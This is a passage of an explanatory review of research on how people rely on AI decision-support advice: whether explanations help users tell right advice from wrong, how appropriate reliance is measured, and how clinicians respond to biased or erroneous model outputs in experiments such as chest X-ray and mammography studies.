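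Advice can also look odd because the user is mistaken. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, imagine a child who has seen only big dogs and takes a very small one for a rat. The advice that it is a dog would surprise the child but be correct. A doctor who has never seen a rare disease could be in the same position. Advice can improve her decision only if it differs from what she would have decided alone, so if she rejects everything that surprises her, she loses the benefit of the advice.

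A bad explanation doesn't prove that the advice is bad. Fok and Weld warn that a user who notices a faulty reason may reject a correct answer, and even if she avoids that mistake, she still has to solve the problem herself.

Users have no way to detect some errors. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records and scores, but one repays and the other defaults. The loan officer could not have known which score would turn out to be wrong. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish such random errors from systematic ones, which follow a pattern that people may be able to learn. If all of a system's errors are random, the most accurate policy is to follow whichever is right more often, the person or the system.

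### Explanations that let the user verify the answer

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the system's advice. In their main example, a system outputs that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the user must either believe this or solve the maze herself. If the system draws the path, she can trace it in seconds and see whether it runs through a wall. She doesn't need to know how the system found the path, so Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision.

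Fok and Weld compare the maze to NP-complete problems, which nobody knows how to solve quickly in general, although a proposed solution is quick to check. Checking a path can show that the maze has a way out, but not that it has none, because another path may work even if the proposed one runs through a wall. How much a path helps the user also depends on the question. If she has to say which of three exits is closest, Fok and Weld conjecture that a path to the recommended exit would not help her much, but that the shortest paths to all three would.

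A feature attribution such as "3 points for breathing, 2 for age" rarely lets a user verify the output the way the path through the maze does. Even if the nurse confirms that the patient is breathing fast, she cannot conclude that he will need intensive care. Occasionally an attribution exposes an obvious flaw, as when a system for diagnosing lung cancer highlights a mark on the scan outside the lung. Fok and Weld think such cases are uncommon, because systems often make mistakes for reasons that seem credible.

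In support, they list 29 results from earlier studies and ask whether people achieved *complementary performance*, meaning that the person and the system together did better than either alone. In 24 of the results, the explanations did not enable verification. People did not achieve complementary performance in 21 of these. In the other three they did, but they also achieved it when given only the advice and a confidence score. People achieved complementary performance in all five results where the explanations did enable verification.

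Fok and Weld developed the theory to explain results that were already known, and they decided which explanations counted as verifiable. The type of task may explain much of the difference between the successes and the failures. The five successes involved mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers, while many of the failures involved forecasts, such as whether a defendant would reoffend.

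Fok and Weld acknowledge that most tasks do not allow easy verification with any kind of explanation. This is a serious limit for decision support, since nobody can verify today that a patient will need intensive care tomorrow. Partial checks may still be worthwhile, and Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can help by making verification easier, even if it remains incomplete. Their standard of complementary performance is also demanding. An explanation that makes a doctor more accurate, but still less accurate than the software, fails this standard even though her patients are better off. Their argument covers only individual decisions, and they agree that faithful explanations may help users learn how a system behaves over time and help developers and auditors find faults.

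### How many mistakes can an overseer afford?

Catching wrong advice is only half of the user's job, because she can also do harm by rejecting right advice. A simple model shows how the two balance. Suppose the system is right with probability *a*. The user accepts right advice with probability *h* and overrides wrong advice with probability *r*. After overriding wrong advice, she finds the correct answer with probability *q*. If only one answer is correct, rejecting right advice always ends in error. The accuracy of the user and the system together is then:

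Joint accuracy = a·h + (1 − a)·r·q

The first term is the right advice she accepts, and the second is the wrong advice she replaces with a correct decision. The system alone would have an accuracy of *a*, so she improves on it only if

(1 − a)·r·q > a·(1 − h)

In other words, she has to correct more errors than she introduces.

Take r = 0.4 and q = 0.8. The first figure is in line with *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which participants overrode 40.0 per cent of wrong advice when they had no explanations. The second is just an assumption. If the system is right 70 per cent of the time, it gives wrong advice in 300 of 1,000 cases. The user overrides 120 of these and decides 96 of them correctly. She can therefore reject up to 96 of the 700 pieces of right advice, or about 13.7 per cent, before she does more harm than good. For more accurate systems, she has much less room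 for error:

| Accuracy of the system alone | Errors the user corrects per 1,000 cases | Share of right advice she can reject before doing harm | Joint accuracy if she rejects 5% of right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 96 | 13.7% | 76.1% |
| 90% | 32 | 3.6% | 88.7% |
| 99% | 3.2 | 0.3% | 94.4% |

A user who rejects one in 20 pieces of correct advice raises the accuracy of the weakest system by about six percentage points but lowers that of the best by more than four. Her judgement is the same in both cases, but the best system makes fewer errors for her to correct and offers more correct advice for her to reject.

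The condition can also be written as a ratio. To be of use, she must be about three times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice when the system is 70 per cent accurate, 11 times as likely at 90 per cent, and 124 times as likely at 99 per cent. These ratios do not depend on *r*, so overriding less often does not lower them.

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) derive related limits for decisions with two options, where overriding wrong advice always gives the right answer (q = 1). If a system has accuracy a, a user who follows less than 2a − 1 of its advice must do worse than the system alone. For a system that is 90 per cent accurate, the threshold is 80 per cent. If she overrides more than 200 of 1,000 recommendations, at most 100 of those overrides can be correct, so more than 100 must be mistakes. If a user can't tell right advice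 from wrong at all and follows a random 70 per cent of the advice from a system that is 70 per cent accurate, her expected accuracy is 58 per cent.

Someone who reviews a very accurate system's outputs case by case will probably make the final decisions less accurate, unless she has a check that almost never flags correct outputs as wrong. Looking for false inputs is such a check, but a general feeling that the score is too high probably isn't. A bank that tells its loan officers to be more sceptical of a score that is 99 per cent accurate may well get worse decisions.

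The power to override is still useful. The figure of 99 per cent may have been measured on other patients or in an earlier year, and if accuracy in the user's hospital has fallen to 70 per cent, she has far more errors to correct. People may also want a human decision-maker for reasons other than accuracy, such as accountability.

### Where the model breaks down

The model gives all errors equal weight, but missing a patient who is getting worse usually matters more than examining one who is fine. Suppose the errors that the nurse corrects are, on average, 20 times as harmful as those she introduces. With a 99 per cent accurate system, she could then reject about 6.5 per cent of correct advice before doing more harm than good, compared with 0.3 per cent when all errors count equally. If the errors she introduces are the more harmful ones, the limit falls below 0.3 per cent.

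The model also uses average rates, which can hide the value of information that only the user has. For example, a nurse might override an alert only when she has seen that the sensor has come loose. She might catch 10 per cent of the wrong advice this way. If she rejects hardly any right advice, she improves even a very accurate system, though only by about one correct decision in 1,000.

The rates will probably change as systems improve. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Dunning and colleagues in which people tended to rely too much on highly skilled AI agents and too little on less skilled ones. If *r* falls to 0.1 and the system is 99 per cent accurate, the user can reject only 0.08 per cent of correct advice before doing harm.

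The value of *q* matters too. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who classify images with a system that is right only 10 per cent of the time. Both can always tell whether it is right. With the system, Avery's accuracy rises from 80 to 82 per cent and Blake's from 50 to 55 per cent. Blake remains less accurate because Blake more often recognises an error without knowing the correct answer.

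### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers can estimate *h* and *r* by counting how often people follow right advice and override wrong advice. But if a loan officer approves an application that also has a good score, she may have reached that decision on her own. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask participants to decide first, then show them the advice and let them change their minds. They use only cases in which either the first decision or the advice was right, but not both, and calculate two rates:

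- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right advice, out of those in which she was wrong at first and the advice was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share of cases in which she kept her own right decision, out of those in which she was right at first and the advice was wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure on 199 people who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. By design, half of the advice was wrong. Participants who saw no explanations switched from a wrong answer to right advice 29.6 per cent of the time (RAIR), and kept a right answer against wrong advice 71.9 per cent of the time (RSR). They therefore switched to wrong advice 28.1 per cent of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. Schemmer and colleagues read the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong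 advice, but it seems more likely that participants usually kept their first answer, whatever the advice was.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) can each mislead when reported alone. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples led to higher RAIR than feature attributions did, but lower RSR than no explanation. Reporting only RAIR would have made the examples look like a clear improvement.

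The method leaves out cases in which the person and the system make the same mistake, although these can do as much harm as any others. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that asking people to decide first may also make them stick to their first answer. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real jobs people see the advice before making their own decision.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found no settled measure of appropriate reliance. Ten studies used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, ten used a simpler count of how often users followed right and wrong advice, and two looked at whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful. Twenty of the 22 tested novices and seven used simulated AI, so their results may not apply to a doctor using a real system in her own specialty.

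### Why trust questionnaires do not measure it

Trust is an attitude, and it does not always match reliance, which is behaviour. A nurse may follow an alert she distrusts because she has no time to check it, or override a system she trusts because she has just examined the patient.

Even when trust predicts whether people follow a system's advice, it may not predict whether they follow only the right advice. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. Participants with higher trust followed more of both the right and the wrong advice. A higher average trust score could therefore accompany better or worse decisions, depending on how often the system was right.

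Stated trust can also be an imprecise predictor of behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), trust ratings explained about 18 per cent of the variation in how far participants followed the AI's recommendations (r = 0.425). People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report less trust. One participant said they checked the system's claims because they distrusted it. A developer who tried to maximise trust might discourage such checking.

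### Following too much, or following in the wrong cases

Judging reliance by whether each output turned out to be right can still be unfair to the user. In the example of the two identical loan applicants, a loan officer who follows both scores relies appropriately on one and overrelies on the other by this measure, although she could not have told them apart. Fok and Weld call this definition *outcome-graded*. They prefer a *strategy-graded* definition, under which relying on the system is appropriate when it can be expected to do better than the person.

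*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure. It defines a person's reliance level as the probability that she follows the advice when it differs from her own judgement. It then compares her with a rational decision-maker who has the same information, knows how often the person and the system are right in each kind of case, and uses those rates to choose between their answers.

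Suppose a loan officer disagrees with the credit score on 40 applications. The score is right on 25 of them and she is right on the other 15. She follows the score 16 times and makes 19 correct decisions in total. If she had always followed it, she would have made 25.

Now suppose that 24 of the applicants are employees, for whom the score is right 21 times, and 16 are self-employed, for whom it is right only four times. A rational decision-maker would follow the score for employees and the loan officer's own judgement for the self-employed, and would get 21 + 12 = 33 decisions right. The loan officer falls 14 short of this, for two reasons:

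- She follows the score too rarely, 16 times instead of 24. A rational decision-maker limited to following it 16 times would use it only for employees and could expect 27 correct decisions. The six decisions lost compared with 33 are the *reliance loss*.
- She follows it on the wrong applications. The eight decisions between 27 and her actual 19 are the *discrimination loss*.

To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that combining the two judgements could add, which here is 33 − 25 = 8. The two losses have different remedies. Telling the loan officer how accurate the score is overall might persuade her to follow it more often, but she would also need to learn that it does badly for the self-employed.

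Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from a law school admission test. They found that participants followed the AI more often than was optimal, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the shortfall from optimal performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so telling participants to trust it less would not have helped much. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little by combining their judgements. That experiment could hardly have shown complementary performance, whatever explanations people received.

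Under this framework, a perfectly rational user who already has the case and the advice gains nothing from an explanation derived from them. Real people may gain from one because they can't take in all the information they have, which fits Fok and Weld's view that a useful explanation makes advice easier to check. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations could instead show users how the advice relates to the truth, for example by identifying cases in which the system tends to fail.

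Guo and colleagues' method requires a record of what each person would have decided alone. It also assumes that she then chooses between her own answer and the system's, so it doesn't fit a doctor who settles on a drug dose between the two. The rational benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is unique. Their main calculation in effect assumes that the rational decision-maker knows the outcomes, which overstates what anyone could achieve, although they report that a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions. The discrimination loss also doesn't show whether a user misjudged the system or her own ability.

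## Do explanations help people tell right advice from wrong?

An explanation helps a person judge advice if it leads her to follow more of the right advice without following more of the wrong advice. Several controlled experiments, mostly with lay participants, have measured both. In most, explanations either made people agree with the system more often, whether it was right or wrong, or made no clear difference to how well they caught its errors.

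### Seeing inside a price model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for, with the help of a linear model. The researchers varied only how they presented the model. Some participants saw a version with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Within each group, some saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and the rest saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions gave the same rounded prediction for all but one apartment.

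In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. For each of the twelve, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The two-input model was simulatable, in Lipton's terms, and people who saw its weights were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model without its weights followed theirs. They would have done better to follow it more closely, because the model was more accurate than they were.

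The last two apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the bathrooms added $1.05 million to the predicted price. People who saw the model's weights had the information to work out that the prediction was far too high, yet they corrected it less than people who didn't see them. The other apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People without a model priced it more accurately than people with one, and among those with a model, people who saw the weights were less accurate than those who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels, had similar results.

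Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they were introduced to the model, and seeing the weights then did no detectable harm. But this experiment also dropped the step of guessing the model's prediction, and that guess might have anchored people on a price that was too high. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped that step too, and seeing the weights was harmful again, so anchoring on the guess cannot be the whole cause.

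Some participants in the fourth experiment also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. But the warning identified the feature that had caused the model's error, and a real system would need a way to find such cases.

The researchers had used the weights to design the unusual apartments, because they could see from the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. The weights were therefore much more useful to someone looking for faults in the model than to someone pricing one apartment after another.

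### Few inputs or many

The same experiments tested whether people are better at judging a simpler model. With the weights visible, people could predict the two-input model's outputs more easily than those of the eight-input model. The number of inputs seemed to have little effect on whether they caught the large errors.

In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-input model with visible weights were the worst at guessing its predictions for ordinary apartments, and their own estimates were the furthest from those predictions and the least accurate. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but both experiments gave the same result. A hospital that shows its nurses a long formula may therefore benefit less than one that shows them a short formula or none.

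This is a limited test of complexity. Both models were linear, and eight inputs are few by the standards of machine learning. The two-input model also ignored six facts that participants could see, so some may have thought it crude. The experiments do not show how people would cope with a large decision tree or neural network.

### Highlighted reviews and law school questions

Many earlier studies had reported that people made better decisions when a system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in the studies they reviewed, the system was much more accurate than the people. In one study, which asked whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, the system alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time. People were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with the system's help. They could have improved this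 much just by agreeing with the system more often, and would have done better still by always agreeing.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases where the system was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online and kept those who passed a short test, which left about 100 people for each version of each task. Each participant judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The system was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the questions.

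One group saw the system's advice and its confidence level, and other groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words or phrases that supported the advice and, in some versions, others that supported the opposite answer. For the law school questions, the explanations were short written arguments. Participants judging reviews found out after each answer whether they had been right, and could earn an extra bonus only by doing better than the system.

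People working with the system were more accurate than either alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy further. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the system 84 per cent. People were right 89 per cent of the time when they saw the system's advice and a confidence score, and 88 per cent when they also saw highlighted words as an explanation.

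These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, an explanation of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the advice was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The effect was reversed on the book reviews, where people who saw the highlighted words did about 5 per cent better when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these errors unaided and so learned to be wary of the system. All these figures depend on few errors, since the system was wrong on only eight of the 50 reviews in each set and seven of the 20 questions.

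Better explanations did not solve the problem. Some groups saw phrases that a person had chosen to highlight, but this didn't significantly improve accuracy. For the law school questions, one of the researchers wrote a logical argument for every answer, including the wrong ones. People may find a wrong answer even harder to reject when the argument for it is well written.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people reasons for the second-best answer whenever the system's confidence was low. People then agreed less with its advice in those cases, as intended, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

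### The average over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the meta-analysis used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

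On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to either comparison.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate. On photographs of birds, people were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent accurate with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they were 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent accurate with the AI, which was less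 accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. If so, users' own knowledge may help them spot wrong advice more than an explanation does.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to put less effort into studying explanations. Their result is weaker than this recommendation implies, because the average effect could also be close to zero if explanations help on some tasks and do harm on others. The analysis looked at whether an explanation was present, so it would treat a path through a maze and a list of feature attributions alike. Results varied greatly between experiments, and they acknowledge that they had too few studies to detect whether explanations work only in certain combinations, such as with particular types of AI. They also note that the tasks and set-ups studied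 may differ from those in which people use AI at work.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found that explanations were associated with larger gains for people with AI over people alone (*p* = 0.002), unlike in their earlier analysis. They used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 54 experiments had tested the AI alone.

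This finding is a reason not to treat the 2024 result as final, but it is only exploratory. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. The AI agents may also have made mistakes, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. More importantly, we would expect a larger gain over people alone if explanations simply made people agree more with a system that outperformed them.

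### Advice on used-car prices

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* separates these possibilities by reporting how people responded to right and wrong advice. The 240 participants, from Germany and Austria, had experience buying or evaluating used cars. Each judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high, with advice from a language model based on the photographs and technical specifications. Three car experts had determined the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right for 12 of the 16.

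All participants saw the model's overall advice. Half of them also saw short written explanations. Separately, half saw the advice split by source, with one verdict based on the photographs and another on the specifications.

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions from 61.8 to 63.9 per cent among people who saw only the overall advice, and from 63.1 to 66.9 per cent among those who also saw the split verdicts. Every correct final decision was counted as appropriate reliance, so by that measure explanations made reliance more appropriate. But they did not help people catch errors. The table divides the same 240 people first by whether they saw explanations and then by whether they saw the split verdicts.

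| What participants saw | Right advice they followed | Wrong advice they overrode |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall advice only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Overall advice and split verdicts | 74.7% | 35.8% |

In 1,000 decisions, people would get right advice 750 times and wrong advice 250 times. With explanations, they would follow the right advice about 35 more times and override the wrong advice about six fewer times. The whole gain in correct decisions therefore came from people agreeing with the model more often when it was right.

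The evidence does not rule out a small improvement in judgement. Agreement with right advice rose by 4.7 points and agreement with wrong advice by 2.3 points, but the difference between these increases could easily be due to chance. The effect on accuracy was only just significant, in a test that checked only for improvement, not for harm.

Splitting the advice by source did not significantly improve accuracy, and it made people worse at catching errors when the two verdicts agreed. In those cases, people who saw the verdicts followed 80.0 per cent of right advice and overrode 25.0 per cent of wrong advice. People who did not see them followed 70.8 per cent of right advice and overrode 37.5 per cent of wrong advice. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference to either rate.

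People apparently took agreement between the verdicts as confirmation, even though the researchers had chosen the listings so that the overall advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same language model, which could make the same mistake twice. A doctor could easily mistake matching diagnoses from two parts of one system for a second opinion.

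The researchers had expected conflicting verdicts to make people more cautious. But conflict did not predict errors in this experiment, so people lost nothing by ignoring it. Conflict might predict errors in a real system, but the experiment cannot show whether people would then learn to use it, particularly as participants never found out which of their decisions were right.

### Why accuracy can rise without better judgement

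Suppose a system gives advice on decisions with two options and is right with probability *a*. An explanation then makes people agree with it more often, by the same amount *d* for right and wrong advice. They gain *a·d* correct decisions and lose (1 − *a*)·*d*, so:

Change in accuracy = a·d − (1 − a)·d = (2a − 1)·d

If an explanation raises agreement with both right and wrong advice by five percentage points, accuracy rises by 2.5 points when the system is right 75 per cent of the time, does not change when it is right half the time, and falls by one point when it is right 40 per cent of the time. The explanation has the same effect on people's behaviour in all three cases, so an experimenter could make it look helpful, useless or harmful by changing the share of right advice.

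Average accuracy can rise even when people become worse at telling right advice from wrong. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether tutors had praised students effectively, for example by recognising a student's effort instead of just writing "good job". Each participant judged 20 responses without help and 20 with each of four kinds of AI advice: a verdict alone, or a verdict with written reasons, highlighted phrases, or both. GPT-4 produced the advice, which was right for 16 of every 20 responses.

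When the trained tutors saw only the AI's verdict, they gave the same wrong answer as the AI in 66.0 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. When they also saw written reasons, this rose to 75.0 per cent. They rejected 15.6 per cent of right advice with reasons, down from 20.6 per cent without them. The reasons increased agreement with wrong advice by nine points and agreement with right advice by only five. Yet the tutors' accuracy rose from 70.3 to 72.6 per cent, because right advice was four times as common. In 1,000 cases, tutors given reasons would follow 40 more pieces of right advice and 18 more of wrong advice than tutors given only the verdict.

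Across all 95 participants, written reasons significantly increased overreliance and reduced underreliance, but did not significantly change accuracy. Highlighting had no significant effect on any of these. Participants' accuracy stayed below the AI's 80 per cent in every condition. Reading the reasons also raised the average time per response from about six or seven seconds to between ten and twelve.

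This experiment's measure of overreliance probably overstates the influence of the advice. Without the AI, participants still answered wrongly in just over half of the cases that the AI got wrong, so some of the errors that Chen and colleagues count as overreliance would have happened anyway. This does not explain why written reasons raised the figure, but each condition included only four wrong pieces of advice, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain.

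A bank that tests a new explanation on its loan officers should therefore not rely on a rise in average accuracy alone. If the gain comes from officers agreeing with the score more often, the bank could get it more simply by telling them to follow the score more often. The gain will also shrink if the score becomes less accurate, for example because the bank starts lending to a new group of customers, and it will become a loss if the score is wrong more often than right for that group.

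### When explanations reduce overreliance

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues reported evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, even without extra steps that force people to think about them. They started from the observation that tasks differ in how much mental effort they take, and explanations in how much effort they take to check.

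Fok and Weld's maze example shows why the time needed to check an answer and the time needed to find one both matter. A path that the user can trace in ten seconds saves her most of the work if solving the maze herself would take two minutes, but very little if she could solve it in ten seconds anyway.

This difference in effort may explain several of the disappointing results. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people took about 17 seconds to judge a review. The highlighted words were quick to read, but people could only check whether they represented the review fairly by reading the rest of it, which was the original task. The weights in the apartment experiments let people check the model's arithmetic, which was correct even when the price was absurd. The explanations of used-car prices described how the language model had reached its conclusion but added no new evidence about the car.

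Explanations may help in ways other than making advice easier to check. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that feature attributions in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel review experiment led people to follow more of the right advice without making them worse at rejecting wrong advice. Half of the advice was wrong, so agreeing more often with all advice, right or wrong, would not have improved accuracy.

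People can also sometimes use a visible contradiction as a warning. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an experiment in which inconsistencies within a single explanation made people rely less on wrong answers specifically. Chen and colleagues describe work by Morrison and colleagues on judging images, in which causal explanations helped people recognise when the AI was wrong. People were also more likely to question the AI's decision when a visual explanation conflicted with a written one. But when both explanations were wrong, the combination could mislead people.

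## Do clinicians and other professionals catch a system's errors?

A doctor can check a system's advice against evidence that most lay participants lack. She may have examined the patient and can often read the scan or blood results herself. In experiments, experienced clinicians resist wrong advice better than beginners do, but they still follow a good deal of it. They also reject a lot of correct advice, which can do as much harm as following wrong advice.

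### Biased models and chest X-rays

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased. According to the medical news publication The Hospitalist, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from hospitals in 13 US states took part in 2022 and 2023. Each assessed nine patients with acute respiratory failure from a description of the symptoms and examination, the laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For every patient, they judged separately whether each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

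The clinicians diagnosed two of the patients without help. For six others, a model scored pneumonia, heart failure and COPD from 0 to 100, and for the last patient the clinicians received advice from a hypothetical colleague. In three of the six cases with a model, the researchers had deliberately biased one of the three scores. According to Syfrah, a website that reproduces the trial's registry entry, one model always gave a high pneumonia score to patients aged 80 or over, another always gave a high heart failure score to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and a third always gave a high COPD score when the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray. Each clinician saw only one of these biases.

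The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see explanations and 231 to see only the scores. The explanations were heatmaps, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that most affected the model's score. They appeared whenever a score was above 50.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No model | (baseline) | about 73% |
| Standard model, scores only | +2.9 points | about 76% |
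| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points | about 77% |
| Biased model, scores only | −11.3 points | about 62% |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points | about 64% |

The biased scores lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard scores raised it. The heatmaps recovered about two of the 11 points lost, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss without heatmaps was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. This means that clinicians diagnosed diseases their patients did not have, the mistake that the biased models encouraged.

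### Why the heatmaps did not protect clinicians

Jabbour and colleagues deliberately built obvious flaws into their models, so these heatmaps should have been easier to use than most explanations, which Fok and Weld thought rarely expose an obvious flaw. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows the X-ray of a patient who did not have pneumonia. The heatmap highlights signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team was surprised when participants did not notice the flaws.

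She suggests that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. A heatmap shows where the model found its evidence, and the clinician has to work out what that evidence was. Colour over the spine could mean that the model used bone density to estimate the patient's age, but a busy doctor might assume the heatmap is imprecise. A doctor who has never learned how such heatmaps work may not recognise the colour as a warning.

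The biases also resembled real medical knowledge, since pneumonia is more common in old people and obesity raises the risk of heart failure. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes a heatmap that highlighted body fat as the reason for a heart failure score. A doctor who knows that her overweight patient is at higher risk could find this sensible, although the model would have given the same score to every patient of that weight.

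A doctor who is not misled by the heatmap still has to make the diagnosis, and these clinicians were wrong about 27 per cent of the time without any model. They had independent evidence in the X-ray and laboratory results, but it was often too ambiguous for them to overrule a confident score.

The bias would have been much easier to find in a large set of patients. An auditor who compared the pneumonia scores of patients aged 79 and 81 would have seen a jump. Each clinician saw only three cases with a biased score, and the patients differed in many other ways.

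The trial was an online survey, so clinicians could not go back to the bedside or order another test, as they might on a ward. The participants were younger than average, and they were clinicians who treat such patients rather than specialists in reading X-rays, who might have learned more from the heatmaps. The result therefore applies most directly to hospital doctors who receive an image model's output alongside everything else they have to consider, which is a common way to use such models.

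### Does experience help?

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had already tested specialists in 2023. For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, they asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the grades, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

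| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong grade more than half the time. A hospital that watched its radiologists work with a reliable system therefore could not tell which of them would catch its mistakes.

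The fall in accuracy overstates the effect of wrong advice. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the study compares wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice. Some of them would have misgraded the 12 mammograms even without a suggestion. The system was also wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases. The estimates are rough because only 27 people took part, split into three groups. Comparing the groups is more informative, because they all saw the same wrong suggestions.

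Another mammography experiment recorded where radiologists looked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This is a problem for the idea that experts can rely on their own evidence, because a false all-clear can stop a radiologist from looking properly at the mammogram in front of her.

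More recent work supports a modest advantage for expertise. In August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study in which clinicians and members of the public judged images of skin diseases. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the clinicians were more resistant to wrong advice and performed best when they saw only the model's prediction, without an explanation. People did better than the AI on images with atypical features or irrelevant artefacts, while the AI did better when the signs of disease were subtle. Experts may therefore be most useful as a check on unusual cases, for which a model has had few similar training examples.

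There is much less evidence about professionals outside medicine, but the trained tutors in Chen and colleagues' experiment also shared most of GPT-4's wrong answers.

### Choosing an antidepressant

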